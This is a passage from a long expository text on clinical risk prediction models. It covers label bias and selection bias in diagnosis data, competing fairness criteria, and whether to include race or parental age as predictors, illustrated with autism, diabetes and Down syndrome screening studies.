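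Even within one country, higher education and higher income can be linked to autism diagnosis in opposite ways. *Is parent education a factor in identifying autism/takiwātanga* used national records of Pacific children in New Zealand. The odds of a diagnosis rose by 8% for each extra year of the parents' education, but were 30% lower in the richest fifth of households than in the poorest. The odds were also 62% lower where neither parent was born in New Zealand.

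The New Zealand study also compared parents under 30 with older parents and found no difference in the odds of a diagnosis (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.19). This is weak evidence about parental age, because it groups 31-year-old parents with 45-year-old parents, and the interval includes the small increases seen in Denmark for parents in their early thirties.

Unequal diagnosis probably does not explain all of the 56% higher odds of an autism diagnosis among children of Danish mothers aged 40 or over. For it to do so, autistic children of these mothers would have to be about one and a half times as likely to be diagnosed as autistic children of mothers aged 25 to 29. The American difference by neighbourhood poverty, 61% against 70%, is a ratio of only 1.15, though Denmark may differ and chart review may understate the gap.

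### When a true association with the label misleads

In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove that adding a predictor can make a model worse under label bias, when the recorded outcome is a skewed measure of the real one. Developers often assume this can't happen because the algorithm will ignore a useless predictor. The paper's main example is a model that predicts crime from arrests. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person probably committed fewer offences, so is less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime.

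In general, let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded one, Z the extra predictor and X the others. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out gives a smaller average squared error for Y whenever

sign of Cov(Y, Z | X) = −sign of Cov(Y′, Z | X).

In other words, among people with the same values of the other predictors, Z is positively associated with the recorded diagnosis and negatively associated with the disease itself, or the reverse. If the record differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the predictors, the usual advice to use more information holds.

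The mother's age could meet this condition in an autism model. Suppose older mothers report their children's difficulties more readily and push harder for an assessment, but their children are no more likely to be autistic. If two children each have three reported difficulties, the older mother's child probably has fewer unreported ones. That child is therefore less likely to be autistic but more likely to be diagnosed, so the model should not use the mother's age. The condition no longer holds if age itself raises the risk enough to outweigh this effect. Developers can measure the association between the mother's age and diagnosis in their own data, but they have to assume whether the association with autism is positive or negative, or measure it in a sample of children whom clinicians have assessed.

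### Health spending as a label for illness

The best-known case of label bias involves a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used the algorithm's inputs, scores and outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

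The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical spending in the following year, and its predictions were well calibrated. At the median score, spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function than White patients with the same score.

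The cause was unequal spending on equally ill people. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, although everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest barriers to care such as transport and work, lower trust in doctors, and discrimination. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

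They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label:

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

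Choosing a different label nearly doubled the Black share of the top group but worsened the prediction of spending. Doctors' judgement changed that share much less. Black patients made up 19.2% of the patients doctors enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with spending cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. But the number of chronic conditions also depends on what was recorded, so it will miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor.

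Later researchers have used the synthetic version of the hospital records that Obermeyer's team released. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues still used spending as the label but removed past spending and demographic facts from the predictors, leaving 128 of 150. At every programme size, the smaller model enrolled more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients, than the larger one. Because they removed both kinds of predictor together, the result does not show the effect of removing demographic facts alone. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a tool that compares possible labels before anyone builds a full model. It used data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data available.

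### Psychiatric categories as training targets

Researchers who used spending as a label could switch to one closer to illness, but psychiatry may have no such alternative. Clinicians diagnose autism, depression and schizophrenia from behaviour, using criteria in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), and no blood test or scan confirms the diagnosis. Van Oosterzee (2024) argues in *AI and mental health* that DSM categories are therefore poor training targets. Two patients with borderline personality disorder can have almost entirely different symptoms and need different treatment, so even a model that predicts the category perfectly offers little guidance on how to treat them.

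Van Oosterzee calls models trained on recorded diagnoses "expert mimicry systems". One model distinguished people with a depression diagnosis from healthy people by their brain scans with an accuracy of 79% to 83%. That accuracy measures agreement with psychiatrists. If the model had found a real biological mechanism that only some of the diagnosed patients shared, its accuracy would fall, because the test would count every disagreement with the diagnosis as an error. To tell whether the model was wrong or had found such a mechanism, researchers would need a second set of labels based on the mechanism, which nobody has yet identified.

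Van Oosterzee also claims that such a model can never be more valid than the clinicians' judgement. This is too strong where the clinicians' errors are scattered or confined to one group. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers relabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative in sets of medical images, then tested the trained models on correct labels. Where the groups looked alike in the images, the models mostly overcame the false labels, because they learned what the disease looked like from the other group. Where the model could easily tell the groups apart, accuracy fell for the mislabelled group. But van Oosterzee's main point is about the category itself, and more correctly applied labels would not fix a category that mixes several conditions.

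Van Oosterzee argues that diagnosing psychiatric patients faster would not improve their outcomes. This practical objection has less force for autism than for depression, since Ben-Sasson and colleagues cite evidence that autistic children gain more from support that starts before age three. For other uses, van Oosterzee recommends labels that can be observed later, such as a suicide attempt or a patient's response to a particular antidepressant.

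### People missing from the data

Even if every label is correct, a dataset can mislead because of who is in it, a problem called selection bias. The Israeli researchers, for example, excluded 4,577 children with other conditions, such as hearing loss and cerebral palsy, from their comparison group. A clinic would have to screen those children too, and some have the delayed milestones that the model uses to predict autism.

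Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, estimate how badly a model could perform in the wider population when developers know little about that population. They start from the model's loss, ℓ, a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from the outcome. Their bound is

average loss in the population ≤ average over the dataset of (w × φ × ℓ).

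The weight w corrects for known differences. If people on low incomes are 30% of the population and 10% of the dataset, each of their records counts three times. The factor φ covers influences on selection, perhaps disability, that developers can see in the dataset but for which they know only the averages and variances in the population. It is how many times more common a record like this one is in the most unfavourable disability group than in the dataset, and it multiplies the loss.

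Liu and colleagues tested the bound by simulating biased selection from 255,612 people in All of Us, an American research programme. The bound was at least as large as the true loss in 97% of the tests, while the best alternative method, which adjusts only for the known influences, gave a large enough estimate in 82%. They then treated MIMIC-IV, a dataset from one Boston hospital, as the biased sample and All of Us as the population. For high blood pressure and diabetes, where they could check the answer, the bound was close to the true loss.

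The bound holds only if the dataset contains every variable that affects selection and includes every kind of person at least occasionally. It also doesn't account for errors in the outcome label. If doctors under-diagnose autism in both the dataset and the population, a small bound means only that the model will predict diagnoses about equally well in both.

### Checking the label against another measurement

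Researchers can detect label bias by measuring the disease in a way that does not depend on who seeks care. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) did this with UK Biobank, which tested every participant's blood on joining, whether or not a doctor had a reason to. Among 186,449 participants, 19% of those with blood sugar in the diabetic range had no diagnosis or treatment on record. The share was 32% for reduced kidney function and 62% for anaemia. One abnormal result is not a diagnosis, however. Many of the anaemia results were mild, and of 452 people with unrecorded anaemia who were tested again a few years later, only 26% were still anaemic.

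Over the next five years, doctors recognised anaemia more often in the most deprived fifth of participants than in the least deprived, by 11 percentage points, and more often in non-white than in white participants, by 14 points. Severity did not explain either difference. The usual bias is the reverse, so a developer who assumed that poorer patients always get fewer diagnoses would have corrected this label in the wrong direction.

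Jeong and colleagues then trained the same kind of model separately on recorded diagnoses and on the blood results, and used each version to choose which 10% of people without a diagnosis to test. The models trained on diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with abnormal results than those trained on blood results. Waiting for later diagnoses did not solve the problem, because the anaemia model that best predicted future diagnoses was the worst at identifying people who were anaemic at the time.

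Autism has no blood test, so the second measurement has to rely on people's judgement. Ben-Sasson and colleagues used referrals for developmental delay, which their model had not used, and found that flagged children had 3.3 times the odds of a referral. This suggests that many false positives had real difficulties. But the referrals came from the same clinics as the labels, so a child the nurses overlooked would probably be missing from both. Chart review, as in the American surveillance programme, is more independent because the reviewers do not rely on the original clinician's conclusion, though they still need a written record of the child's behaviour.

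Active assessment avoids that limitation. Suppose specialists examined 5,000 randomly chosen children from each group in the example at the start of this section. They would find about 100 cases in each group, with about 80 already on record in group A and 40 in group B. The estimated chances that a case is diagnosed would be 80% and 40%, with margins of error of about 8 and 10 percentage points. Dividing the model's risks by these chances gives 2% for both groups. A common shortcut is to assume the same chance of diagnosis for everyone. With the average of 60%, the corrected risks would be 2.7% and 1.3%, and group A would still appear to have twice the risk.

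Examining 10,000 children is expensive, so specialists could examine every child the model flags and a random tenth of the rest, then count each case found in the random sample ten times. They still need to examine some unflagged children, because a model trained on incomplete diagnoses gives its lowest scores to the kinds of children doctors tend to miss.

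## What it means for a risk model to treat groups fairly

Suppose a clinic's autism model gives accurate risks for every group of children, undistorted by missing diagnoses. If autism is more common among the children of older parents, the model will flag a larger share of them. Unaffected children of older parents will then usually be more likely to get a false alarm than unaffected children of younger parents, which the older parents might consider unfair. The clinic could adjust the model until false alarms were equally common among unaffected children in both groups, but a flag would then mean a higher risk in one group than in the other. Only a perfect model can avoid both problems when autism rates differ between the groups.

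### Four criteria

Let Y = 1 mean that a person has the disease, A the person's group, R the predicted risk and F = 1 a flag. Researchers compare groups mainly by four criteria:

- Calibration within groups: P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r. Predicted risks match observed rates in every group.
- Equal sensitivity: P(F = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) is the same for every group. Affected people have the same chance of a flag whichever group they belong to.
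- Equal false positive rates: P(F = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) is the same for every group. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unaffected people whom the model flags, or 1 − specificity.
- Equal flagging rates: P(F = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group, whatever the outcomes.

Requiring a model to flag the same share of people in every group rarely suits medicine, because even a perfect model fails this test when a disease is more common in one group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers the test better suited to hiring or university admissions.

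Some researchers also ask for an equal PPV in every group. This is close to calibration, but the PPV averages over everyone above the threshold, so a calibrated model can have a lower PPV in one group if a larger share of that group's flagged people have risks just above the threshold.

### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova's paper concerns a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high-risk. The developer replied that the PPV was the same for both races. Both claims were correct, because 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended in the data, which covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. When the rates differ this much, an equal PPV makes the error rates unequal.

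To see why, take a group with base rate p. The model correctly flags a share of the group equal to p × sensitivity. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the false flags by the unaffected share of the group, 1 − p, gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity.

If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 children of younger parents and 10,000 children of older parents, and 1% of the children in the first group and 3% in the second are autistic. For the younger parents' children, the model has a sensitivity of 75% and a PPV of 10%. The table shows three possible results for the older parents' children, each of which matches the younger group on two measures and differs on another.

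| | Younger parents | Older parents: same PPV and sensitivity | Older parents: same sensitivity and FPR | Older parents: same PPV and FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic children | 100 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Autistic children flagged | 75 | 225 | 225 | 73 |
| Other children flagged | 675 | 2,025 | 661 | 661 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 75% | 75% | 24% |
| FPR | 6.8% | 20.9% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| PPV | 10% | 10% | 25% | 10% |

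The three results for older parents would need models of different accuracy. With a given model, a clinic can only move the threshold, which changes sensitivity and the false positive rate together. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) gives an example. A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% has a PPV of 50% in a group where 20% of people have the outcome, and 63% in a group where 30% do. Lowering the second group's PPV to 50% requires flagging more of its members, which raises the test's sensitivity in that group to about 90% and its false positive rate from 20% to 39%.

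Prenatal screening for Down syndrome has the same conflict. In *First-trimester screening for trisomies 21 and 18*, screening found 89.8% of affected pregnancies in women aged 35 or over, but it also flagged 15.2% of their unaffected ones. Because these women had a higher risk before the test, less worrying results could put them over the threshold.

Engels, Twisk and colleagues (2013) tried to remove this effect in *Age independent first trimester screening for Down syndrome* by dividing each woman's final risk by her risk from age alone. The result is almost exactly the likelihood ratio of her marker results. In 32,448 tests, this method was about as likely as the standard one to give a correct prediction at every age.

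If the markers are equally informative at every age, a threshold on this ratio gives every age group the same sensitivity and false positive rate, but women who are flagged can have very different risks. Suppose the threshold is 5. A woman of 25 with a ratio of 5 is flagged with a risk of 1 in 269, while a woman of 40 with a ratio of 4 is not flagged, although her risk is 1 in 22. The older woman would surely want to know her actual risk when deciding whether to have a diagnostic test.

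### Fair use

Another standard compares each group's predictions with the alternatives open to that same group. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, start from the idea that people who supply a personal fact should get better predictions in return. Let E_g(h) be the error that a model h makes on average in group g. A model uses an attribute fairly if, for every group g and every other group g′,

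E_g(model for g) ≤ E_g(model without the attribute)

E_g(model for g) ≤ E_g(model for g′).

The first condition means that no group would do better by withholding the attribute, and the second means that none would do better by lying about it. Developers can check both by training one extra model without the attribute.

Adding a demographic attribute to a model often makes it less accurate for some groups, even when it improves accuracy overall. In a dataset of 1,152 people tested for sleep apnoea, adding age and sex to a model cut its error from 20.4% to 19.4%. For women under 30, the error fell from 38.1% to 26.8%. But it rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60, and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. These are training errors, but the test data showed the same pattern.

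This can happen because a simple model adds separate adjustments for age and sex. Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate it with invented data in which young men and old women all have a disease, and young women and old men do not. A model without age and sex flags nobody and makes 50 errors in 101 people. A model with the two separate adjustments flags everyone except the old men and makes 24 errors, but all 24 are in young women, whom the first model classified correctly. A model that adds one amount for an older mother and another for an older father could similarly misjudge children with two older parents.

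Suriyakumar and colleagues examined six clinical datasets. The usual method, a logistic regression with one adjustment per attribute, left at least one group significantly worse off on error rate in four datasets, and on AUC or calibration in five. Training a separate model for each group helped in some datasets but harmed groups in others, because each model had fewer patients to learn from.

Their most detailed case is a model that predicts death among 2,066 intensive-care patients on continuous dialysis. Adding sex and race reduced the overall error by 1.4 percentage points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men in the "other" race category. The men in the "other" category would have had more accurate predictions if they had reported any different race. For Black women, the model was wrong more than half the time, and a model trained only on their records cut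 the error by over 30 points. The simplest remedy for a group that loses accuracy is to use the model without sex and race for that group.

The check has limits. Some groups were very small (the apnoea data had 48 women under 30), which left many comparisons inconclusive. A group can also gain on average while some of its members lose. The result is also no more reliable than the outcome label.

None of the autism models described earlier came with a fair-use check for parental age. In the earlier invented example, the mother's age would pass the calibration part of such a check, because adding it corrected the predictions for both groups of children.

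### What the flag leads to

Using a risk model fairly assumes that people want accurate predictions, but a loan applicant wants a good score whether or not it is accurate. Paulus and Kent call a decision polar if one end of the scale is always better for the person it concerns, and non-polar if the person and the decision-maker both want the most accurate estimate.

Many medical decisions are non-polar, meaning that an accurate prediction serves the patient best. A patient considering a statin gains nothing from an understated risk of heart disease or from an exaggerated one, which could lead to needless treatment. Paulus and Kent argue that an unbiased model is enough for these decisions, and that leaving out a sensitive attribute that improves predictions leads to worse decisions for everyone. Predictions are polar when people want to rank high, as when the predictions ration a scarce service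 such as donor organs or intensive care, or low, as when they lead to coercion, such as in screening for child abuse or involuntary commitment.

The same autism flag could fall into any of these categories, depending on what follows it. In the table, 2,025 children of older parents are false alarms. If a flag leads to a free assessment that parents can decline, the parents mostly need to know what the flag means. If it leads to unwanted home visits, each false alarm is an intrusion, and the difference between false positive rates of 20.9% and 6.8% matters a great deal.

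If assessments are scarce, an autistic child the model doesn't flag misses an assessment, so sensitivity matters most. In the version of the table with equal PPV and sensitivity, the model flags 750 children of younger parents and 2,250 children of older parents. Suppose the clinic has 3,000 places and these are the 3,000 children with the highest predicted risks. Equal flagging rates would give each group 1,500 places. That would move 750 places from children above the risk threshold to children below it, so the clinic would find fewer autistic children.

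Paulus and Kent argue that a lender should not use race even if it predicts default, and that similar principles presumably apply to rationing health care. One remedy they propose is to limit models used for such decisions to predictors with a well-established causal role. Maternal age would qualify in Down syndrome screening, but its causal role in autism is less certain, so using it to ration autism assessments would be harder to defend.

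It is not always easy to classify a use as polar or non-polar. Doctors use the same estimate of kidney function to choose drug doses, a non-polar use, and to rank patients for transplants, a polar one. Offering an autism assessment is non-polar while assessments are freely available, but becomes polar if a waiting list develops and they have to be rationed.

### Forcing groups to match

If a clinic wants equal error rates or flagging rates across groups, its developers can train the model to aim for them. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) tested the drawbacks of doing this. They used hospital records from Stanford, insurance claims covering 8 million patients, and intensive-care records from Boston. The outcomes were death, a long stay and readmission within 30 days, and the sensitive attributes were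 race and ethnicity, sex, and age, giving 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute.

For each combination, they trained neural networks to minimise

prediction loss + λ × difference between groups,

where a larger λ puts more weight on making the groups alike. They tried ten values of λ and six ways of measuring the difference, some based on all patients' predictions and others comparing only patients with the same outcome.

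The penalties usually narrowed the difference they targeted but made predictions worse within nearly every group. Penalties aimed at equal error rates lowered accuracy for all groups, with few exceptions, and generally harmed calibration. Penalties aimed at equal flagging rates had more varied effects. In the Stanford readmission model, one raised the AUC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. The authors caution that a different training method, one that treats fairness as a fixed constraint instead of a penalty, might worsen predictions less.

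In an earlier experiment, *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues (2019) trained a model on 250,509 Stanford patients to predict heart attacks, strokes and fatal heart disease. They trained a second network to identify a patient's group from the model's prediction and the patient's outcome, and trained the model to make this as hard as possible. When the groups were defined by age, the relative variation in false negative rates between them fell by nearly 90%, but the AUC also fell, from 0.773 to 0.694.

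Within the four age groups, however, the AUC fell by at most 0.037, and in one it did not fall. Much of the overall loss must therefore have come from ranking patients of different ages against each other. The disease was recorded in 0.6% of patients aged 40 to 55 and 4.0% of those over 75, and a model whose predictions don't reveal a patient's age can't make full use of that difference. The same would happen, on a smaller scale, if developers required an autism model to have equal error rates across parental ages.

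### What a difference between groups can show

A good risk model can have different error rates in different groups. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) consider groups that differ in various ways and find that even the best possible model, with unlimited, representative data, generally performs differently across them.

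In one of their scenarios, the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in affected people of both groups. This roughly describes Down syndrome in younger and older women, if the markers are equally informative at every age. A model that ignores age then has the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate at every age, as the method of Engels and colleagues would. Adding age improves the predictions and calibrates them within each group, but makes the error rates unequal.

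Groups can also have different predictor values while people with the same values have the same risk, whatever their group. Knowing someone's group then adds nothing to the prediction. To test for this, an analyst can reweight the whole population so that its predictors match those of one group, then compare the model's performance in that group and in the reweighted population. If reweighting removes the difference in performance, the predictors explain it. But the difference can also disappear when the model fits badly, if it is equally bad for everyone with the same predictors.

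The false positive rate is also a poor measure of how well a group fares, as Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. Suppose the clinic in the table screened another 10,000 children of older parents, all unaffected and at such low risk that it flagged none. The group's false positive rate would fall from 20.9% to 10.3%, but the 2,025 families with false alarms would be no better off.

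A high false positive rate sometimes reveals an error. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes Danish fetal growth charts based on Scandinavian babies. A healthy fetus whose parents are of Southeast Asian descent may be naturally smaller, and the chart may wrongly class it as too small, which leads to extra tests and worry. A better reference chart would fix this. In Down syndrome screening, by contrast, the higher false positive rate among older women comes largely from a real difference in risk.

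### Parental age and race

Pfohl and colleagues objected in 2020 that fairness methods treat sensitive attributes as interchangeable. They argue that health differences between races should be read mainly as effects of racism, whereas those between the sexes may partly reflect physiology. Parental age raises the question of whether children of older and younger parents have the same claim to equal treatment as racial groups.

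Parents' ages at a child's birth are, like race, permanent facts that the child did not choose. Rules based on parental age therefore cannot rely on a common defence of age limits, that everyone who lives long enough passes through every age, so a rule that disadvantages old people can treat everyone alike over a lifetime. Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that fair use should apply to attributes people cannot change, which for the child include parental age.

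Being born early is permanent and unchosen, as race is, but few people would say that premature babies must have the same false positive rate as other babies. Requiring equal error rates therefore needs a further reason. For race, that reason is a long history of unjust treatment, which has caused some of the differences in disease. Even an accurate model can pass on the effects of that injustice, for example by ranking people lower for a service because they received worse care in the past.

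Older women's babies are more likely to have Down syndrome because eggs age, not because of injustice. A woman of 40 who gets a false alarm may have a complaint about how the clinic treats her afterwards, but the higher false positive rate for women her age does not wrong her by itself.

Fairness is harder to judge for autism. If older parents' children are diagnosed more often partly because their parents are richer and can get assessments more easily, the model will rank the children of younger, poorer parents too low, which is unfair to them. Flagging the same share of each group would help if autism were equally common in both. But if parental ageing raises the risk, equal rates would take assessment places from children who are more likely to need them. A clinic can only tell which is true by assessing children directly.

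Autistic children also have a claim that does not depend on any group's history, because each of them has the same need to be found, whatever their parents' age. A single risk threshold tends to miss a larger share of them in the lower-risk group, which here is the children of younger parents. In Paulus and Kent's example, sensitivity was 80% in the lower-risk group and 90% in the other. The clinic could lower the threshold for children of younger parents, but their families would then get more false alarms. The harm from these would be small if a flag led to a short check by a nurse, but large if it led to a visit from social services.

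## Keeping or removing a demographic predictor

When a demographic fact predicts a disease, developers can keep it in the model, remove it, or replace it with a measurement of whatever it stands for. Most of the evidence on this choice concerns race, which American doctors entered into many formulas until objections grew around 2020. Several professional bodies have since dropped race, but some researchers argue that this harms the patients the change was meant to protect. Developers face the same choice with parental age, but there are far fewer studies of it.

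### The case for removing race

Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, list thirteen medical tools whose results changed with the patient's race. Five of them show the pattern that worried them:

| Tool | What race changed | How a patient could lose care |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure score, for the risk of dying in hospital | Three extra points for anyone who is not Black | Black patients look safer, so fewer may see a cardiologist |
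| Heart surgery calculator | Risk of death in a low-risk bypass rises from 0.492% for a White patient to 0.586% for a Black one | Surgeons may advise Black patients against the operation |
| Kidney function (eGFR) | Estimate multiplied by 1.16 or 1.21 for Black patients | Later referral to a specialist or a transplant list |
| FRAX, American version | Fracture risk multiplied by 0.43 for Black women, 0.50 for Asian women and 0.53 for Hispanic women | Later treatment for weak bones |
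| Vaginal birth after a caesarean | Lower estimated chance of success for Black and Hispanic women | Fewer offers to attempt a vaginal birth |

The heart failure score lowers a Black patient's estimated risk and the surgery calculator raises it, but either change could lead to less care.

Vyas and colleagues argue that race is very unlikely to be a genetic cause of such differences, because people vary more within racial groups than between them. Where race predicts an outcome, it probably reflects the effects of racism, such as long-term stress. A formula that adjusts for race therefore treats the effects of racism as biological. When doctors act on the adjusted number, people who were already worse off may also lose treatment. The categories are also crude. Doctors have no guidance on whether a Dominican woman who is both Black and Hispanic should get both deductions in the birth calculator,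 or which kidney formula suits a patient with a White mother and a Black father.

Vyas and colleagues still want researchers to record race, because inequalities can't be detected without it. They want doctors to ask, before adjusting a formula for race, whether the evidence for the adjustment is robust, whether a plausible causal mechanism justifies it, and whether it would relieve or worsen inequality.

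Race could help predict a disease without causing it, although such predictors may not hold elsewhere. The STONE score for kidney stones gave three of its thirteen points for not being Black, but when other researchers tested it on new patients, race did not predict stones. In *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race*, the odds of bowel cancer or its precursors were 1.08 times as high for African American patients as for European American patients after adjustment for other factors, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.54. Building a racial difference into a model for those patients would have added noise.

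The claim that race stands for disadvantage can be a reason to keep race in a formula or to remove it. If racism has raised a woman's risk of heart disease, a formula that ignores this will understate her risk. The claim favours removal when including race changes the estimate in a way that leads to less care, or when the recorded outcome itself reflects unequal treatment. The outcome used in the birth calculator may reflect unequal treatment, since whether a labour ends in a vaginal birth depends partly on when the doctor decides to operate. The calculator's developers also found that marital status and type of insurance predicted success, but they included only race and ethnicity, which is hard to defend on predictive grounds.

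Each tool has to be checked separately to see whether its adjustment denies anyone treatment. Vyas and colleagues also cite the algorithm that ranked patients by expected medical spending, but its fault was using spending as the outcome label, and it did not use race.

### The case for keeping race

The economist Charles Manski takes the opposite view. For Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, race is simply one more observable fact that may improve a prediction. Let x be what a doctor knows apart from race, such as age and weight, and z the patient's race. The aware risk P_xz is the share of people with the same x and z who have the disease. The blind risk P_x is the average of the aware risks, weighted by how common each race is among people with the same x:

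P_x = Σ P(z | x) × P_xz.

A doctor who knows only P_x must give the same advice to everyone with the same x. That advice is wrong for anyone whose own P_xz lies on the other side of the treatment threshold from P_x. A doctor who also knows z could always ignore it, so on average the extra information cannot lead to worse decisions.

This reasoning needs accurate estimates of P_xz in every group. Real models often lack them, as with the dialysis model whose error rate rose for Black men when its developers added sex and race. The reasoning also assumes that asking about race does no harm. Manski considers the objection that many patients take offence, but knows of no research on how many do. He suggests that some patients might prefer that doctors leave race out, other things being equal, but accept its use if it benefited their health enough. He also accepts that race might become irrelevant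 if doctors knew a patient's DNA and environment. The disagreement then depends heavily on the size of the health benefit, which researchers can measure.

### Diabetes risk in Asian and White adults

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model blind to race and ethnicity can misjudge people. Its models were trained on data from about 18,000 adults aged 18 to 70 in NHANES, an American health survey that tests participants' blood. The blind model used only age and body mass index, and the aware model added race and ethnicity.

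The blind model underestimated diabetes among Asian, Black and Hispanic adults and overestimated it among White adults. People usually benefit from screening if their risk is above about 1.5%. At that threshold, the blind model would leave nearly 14% of Asian adults unscreened who could expect to benefit, and it would screen about 9% of White adults who could expect to be worse off for it. The aware model had no such systematic errors.

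Because the survey tested participants' blood, the researchers could count people with diabetes whom no doctor had diagnosed. When they trained a model that included race on doctors' diagnoses alone, it underestimated the risk in every group, and most of all among Black, Asian and Hispanic adults. Keeping race in a model therefore does not correct for bias in the diagnoses used to train it.

### Why better predictions change few decisions

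Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, used the same survey to ask how much patients would gain from the better predictions. They set the cost of screening one person at 1, including the time off work, and the benefit of finding a case of diabetes at 70. For a person with risk p, the expected gain from screening is

70 × p − 1,

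which is positive when p is above 1/70, or 1.43%. Two of the patients that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe show what a wrong recommendation costs:

| | Asian patient, aged 30, body mass index 21.5 | White patient, aged 40, body mass index 20.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk according to the blind model | 1.15% | 1.9% |
| Actual rate among similar patients | about 2% | 1.3% |
| Advice from the blind model | No screening | Screening |
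| Advice from the aware model | Screening | No screening |
| Loss from the blind model's advice | 0.40 | 0.09 |

If a screening costs $100, the Asian patient loses $40 and the White patient $9. Both losses are small because both patients are close to the threshold, where screening and not screening are about equally good. People far from the threshold get the same advice from either model, even if their predicted risk changes a lot.

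| Group | Share who get the same advice from both models | Average gain per person from the aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | 0.077 |
| White | 93% | 0.016 |
| Hispanic | 96% | 0.0005 |
| Black | 97% | 0.0004 |

The gain for Asian adults is worth about $8 each, and the average gain across the whole population is about $1.50. The blind model also underestimates risk for Black and Hispanic adults, but they gain almost nothing. About nine in ten of them are already above the threshold, so correcting the estimate rarely changes the advice. For 100 million adults, an average gain of $1.50 would total $150 million.

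*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) extends the same team's analysis to three other diseases. It uses NHANES for heart disease and breast cancer, and the National Lung Screening Trial, with about 54,000 participants, for lung cancer. Net benefit here is the number of treated or screened people who have the disease, minus the costs of treating or screening everyone selected.

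| Decision | Risk threshold | Same advice from both models | Net benefit of the blind model per 10,000 people | Extra net benefit from adding race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins for heart disease | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Preventive drugs for breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Scans for lung cancer | 2% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

Adding race as a predictor raised net benefit by about 0.5% for heart disease, 4% for breast cancer and 1% for lung cancer. No racial group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any disease.

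The researchers derived race-blind models from established race-aware ones by calculating each person's risk as if he or she belonged to each racial group in turn, then averaging the results. They assumed that the race-aware models were correct, which guarantees that race helps on average. A race-blind model trained from scratch with other predictors might be better than the averaged one, so race might add even less than they estimated. Race might add more if early treatment helps some groups more than others.

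The gains are much larger when care is scarce, because people near a rationing threshold would still benefit from treatment. Suppose there are only enough statins for the quarter of adults at highest risk, those above 12%. Coots and colleagues estimate that an aware model would then raise the net benefit for Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, a 15% increase over the blind model's 533. In the diabetes example, screening a person with a 5% risk instead of someone with an 8% risk loses 70 × 0.03, or 2.1 times the cost of a screening.

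Using race is also hardest to defend when care is rationed. When care is plentiful, using it is less objectionable but also less beneficial. Coots and colleagues conclude that a good reason to avoid race, such as patients' trust in doctors, could outweigh the modest benefit of using it in ordinary screening.

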